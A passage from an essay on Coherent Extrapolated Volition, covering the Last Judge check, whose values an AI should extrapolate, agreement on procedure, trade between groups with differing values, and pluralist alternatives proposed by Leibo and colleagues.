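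The Last Judge would face a similar problem. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would be disgusted by interracial marriage. He expects any future much better than the present to contain something that horrifies us, so he would want an unusually tolerant judge. Arbital suggests letting the judge communicate only a yes or no, perhaps by putting them in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. This would stop the programmers from using what the judge saw to steer the result.

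Refusing to look at CEV's result at all would also be dangerous. If the ancient Greeks built CEV and looked at the result, they might reject it because it had no glorious deaths in battle. But if they didn't look and had made a technical mistake, they might turn the world into paperclips.

### Whose volition counts?

The check gives the contributors extra power, so one might ask why they should extrapolate anyone's values but their own. Arbital answers that leaving other people out would be unfair and would give them a reason to fight the contributors. It proposes including everyone now alive as a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating.

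Arbital leaves out other mammals because we might be wrong about their moral importance, and because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. If we ought to protect them, our own extrapolated volitions can provide for that. But the project's contributors could use the same arguments to leave out everyone else. Arbital therefore relies more on the fact that animals don't sponsor the project and can't withdraw their support, and it says much the same about the dead.

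But babies and tribes who have never heard of AI can't withdraw their support either. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, and because they will live in the future the AI shapes. Many animals will live in that future too. A reader who thinks animals matter as much as babies will see the boundary at humans as a moral judgement, even if it is also a convenient place to stop arguing.

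A reader commenting on the Arbital page lists other possible rules, such as counting everyone who has ever lived, counting future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. The reader doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule might be to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to obstruct the project.

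A much more restrictive option is to extrapolate the volition of only a select group, such as Nobel laureates in subjects other than peace. One argument is that modelling a few hundred people is easier than modelling billions. A small and fairly similar group might also agree more clearly, and people who have devoted their lives to science might be more civilised than average. If the group's volition turned out badly, the larger group could still try again.

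But winning a prize for chemistry is weak evidence of moral character, and the conditions would already make everyone else more intelligent and better informed. The laureates' similarity is also a disadvantage if we want to know what humanity agrees on. A lottery would solve the practical problem more fairly. With 10,000 people chosen at random, the AI could usually estimate the share of humanity that supports something to within one percentage point, but it would probably miss very small groups. A view that one person in a million holds has a 99% chance of not appearing in the sample.

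Yudkowsky says that programmers who use their own idea of wisdom to choose whom to extrapolate are "taking over the world by proxy". He argues that if the best people aren't good enough, the AI must extrapolate them further, and it might as well extrapolate everyone. This argument assumes that people who start further from wisdom would catch up. If they wouldn't, the result depends on whom we include, and we have no neutral way to choose.

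### Agreeing on a procedure

People who disagree about values might still agree to run CEV. Arbital compares them to two scientists who dispute the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and a compromise would satisfy neither. But they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from evidence. Arbital concedes that this agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer.

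In Yudkowsky's story, the al-Qaeda programmers and an atheist reach agreement of this kind, because each side can advise the other to extrapolate everyone in the world. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so Yudkowsky thinks the programmers would also advise extrapolating to medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam.

In the original story, the two sides never learn what the extrapolation would produce, and the programmers still want to destroy Israel and the United States. The two sides agree only on advice, which each expects to favour its own values. Yudkowsky asks whether AI projects this cautious would have anything to fight over, and answers that he doesn't know. He thinks that as long as the projects didn't know, they could agree not to care. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications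 to generative artificial intelligence*, misread the story as ending with both sides sharing "a single coherent extrapolated volition".

Their agreement might not last. If an experiment proves one of the scientists wrong, he has a reason to change his mind about the electron. But if CEV produces an atheist future, the al-Qaeda programmers learn what other people would want, and they needn't conclude that they were wrong about God. They might also start arguing again before seeing any result, because if extrapolating values a medium distance favours Islam and extrapolating them further favours atheism, a dispute about how far to extrapolate is partly a dispute about religion.

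### Trading instead of agreeing

People's disagreements also matter less when there is more to share. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, observes that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. He thinks an AI aligned with human values needs to find outcomes that satisfy everyone with the resources available, without settling all their disagreements.

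More resources help most when people want things only for themselves. The reader who commented on Arbital's page points out that many people also care about what happens in the world as a whole. Someone who wants every galaxy to contain as much happiness as possible will want all of them used that way, however many there are.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse therefore consider trade between groups with different values. In their main example, most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants the greatest total welfare. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies we can reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without adopting the other's values.

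To see why this works, suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. Fred cares only about ours, and Steve values all of them equally. If they split every galaxy in half, each gets 50% of what he wants. If Fred takes our galaxy and Steve takes the other 999, Fred gets 100% and Steve gets 99.9%. But if Fred also values all the galaxies equally, and wants to use them in a way Steve considers worthless, they can't do better than 50% each by trading galaxies.

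Groups with different values can sometimes create things that satisfy both. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. This may be harder for people whose values are very similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both care most about worship but have different gods. Each might make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other, because nothing they could build would satisfy both gods.

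Trade also creates a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Unlike Cederborg's fanatics, she has no wish to hurt anything, but Bob may still end up worse off than if she had never existed. On views that give great weight to suffering, carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent this.

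Trade also does not settle who owns what at the start. The deal between Fred and Steve assumes that each begins with half of every galaxy. If a majority owned everything, or could ban whatever the minority wanted to build, the minority might have nothing to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a bargain depends on each side's power and on what would happen without a deal. So an AI that arranged trades would still need a rule for dividing resources beforehand.

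### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and colleagues think we should stop looking for a hidden objective that everyone shares. Societies already contain deep disagreements that no argument will remove, and laws, courts, legislatures and informal norms keep these from turning into serious conflict. Leibo and colleagues call behaviour that fits such norms "appropriate". What is appropriate varies with the setting, so an AI assistant for comedy writing should not speak in the same way as one for a kindergarten teacher. They would rather have many AI systems, which different communities could adapt, than one system designed to please everybody.

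The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguishes between "thin" and "thick" moralities. A thin morality contains only what people from all cultures could accept, while a thick one also includes the customs and loyalties of one culture. On Walzer's view, people's morality is thick from the start. They feel a breach of a local custom as strongly as a breach of a shared rule, and may not know which of their rules other cultures share. An AI that acted only on the shared rules would therefore leave out much of what people care about.

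Leibo and colleagues also say that CEV attributes all moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that our best selves would reject. Yudkowsky listed causes like these, but he also allowed for disagreement that would remain without them. Under his rules, the AI would act on the wishes that cohere and leave people to settle the rest, perhaps with the courts and customs that Leibo and colleagues have in mind. The two views differ more about who decides. Under CEV, an AI estimates what people would want and can act on it against their present objections. Leibo and colleagues want people to negotiate with each other as they are. They expect any decision about a shared AI system to have losers, and they want those people to stay engaged in society.

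Settling disputes this way has an advantage over CEV, since people can see a court's decision and appeal against it, while nobody can check what their idealised self would have said. But a peaceful settlement can be terrible for anyone who had no part in making it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. Slave owners could settle their disputes with one another in court, by rules they all accepted, without giving the slaves any say.
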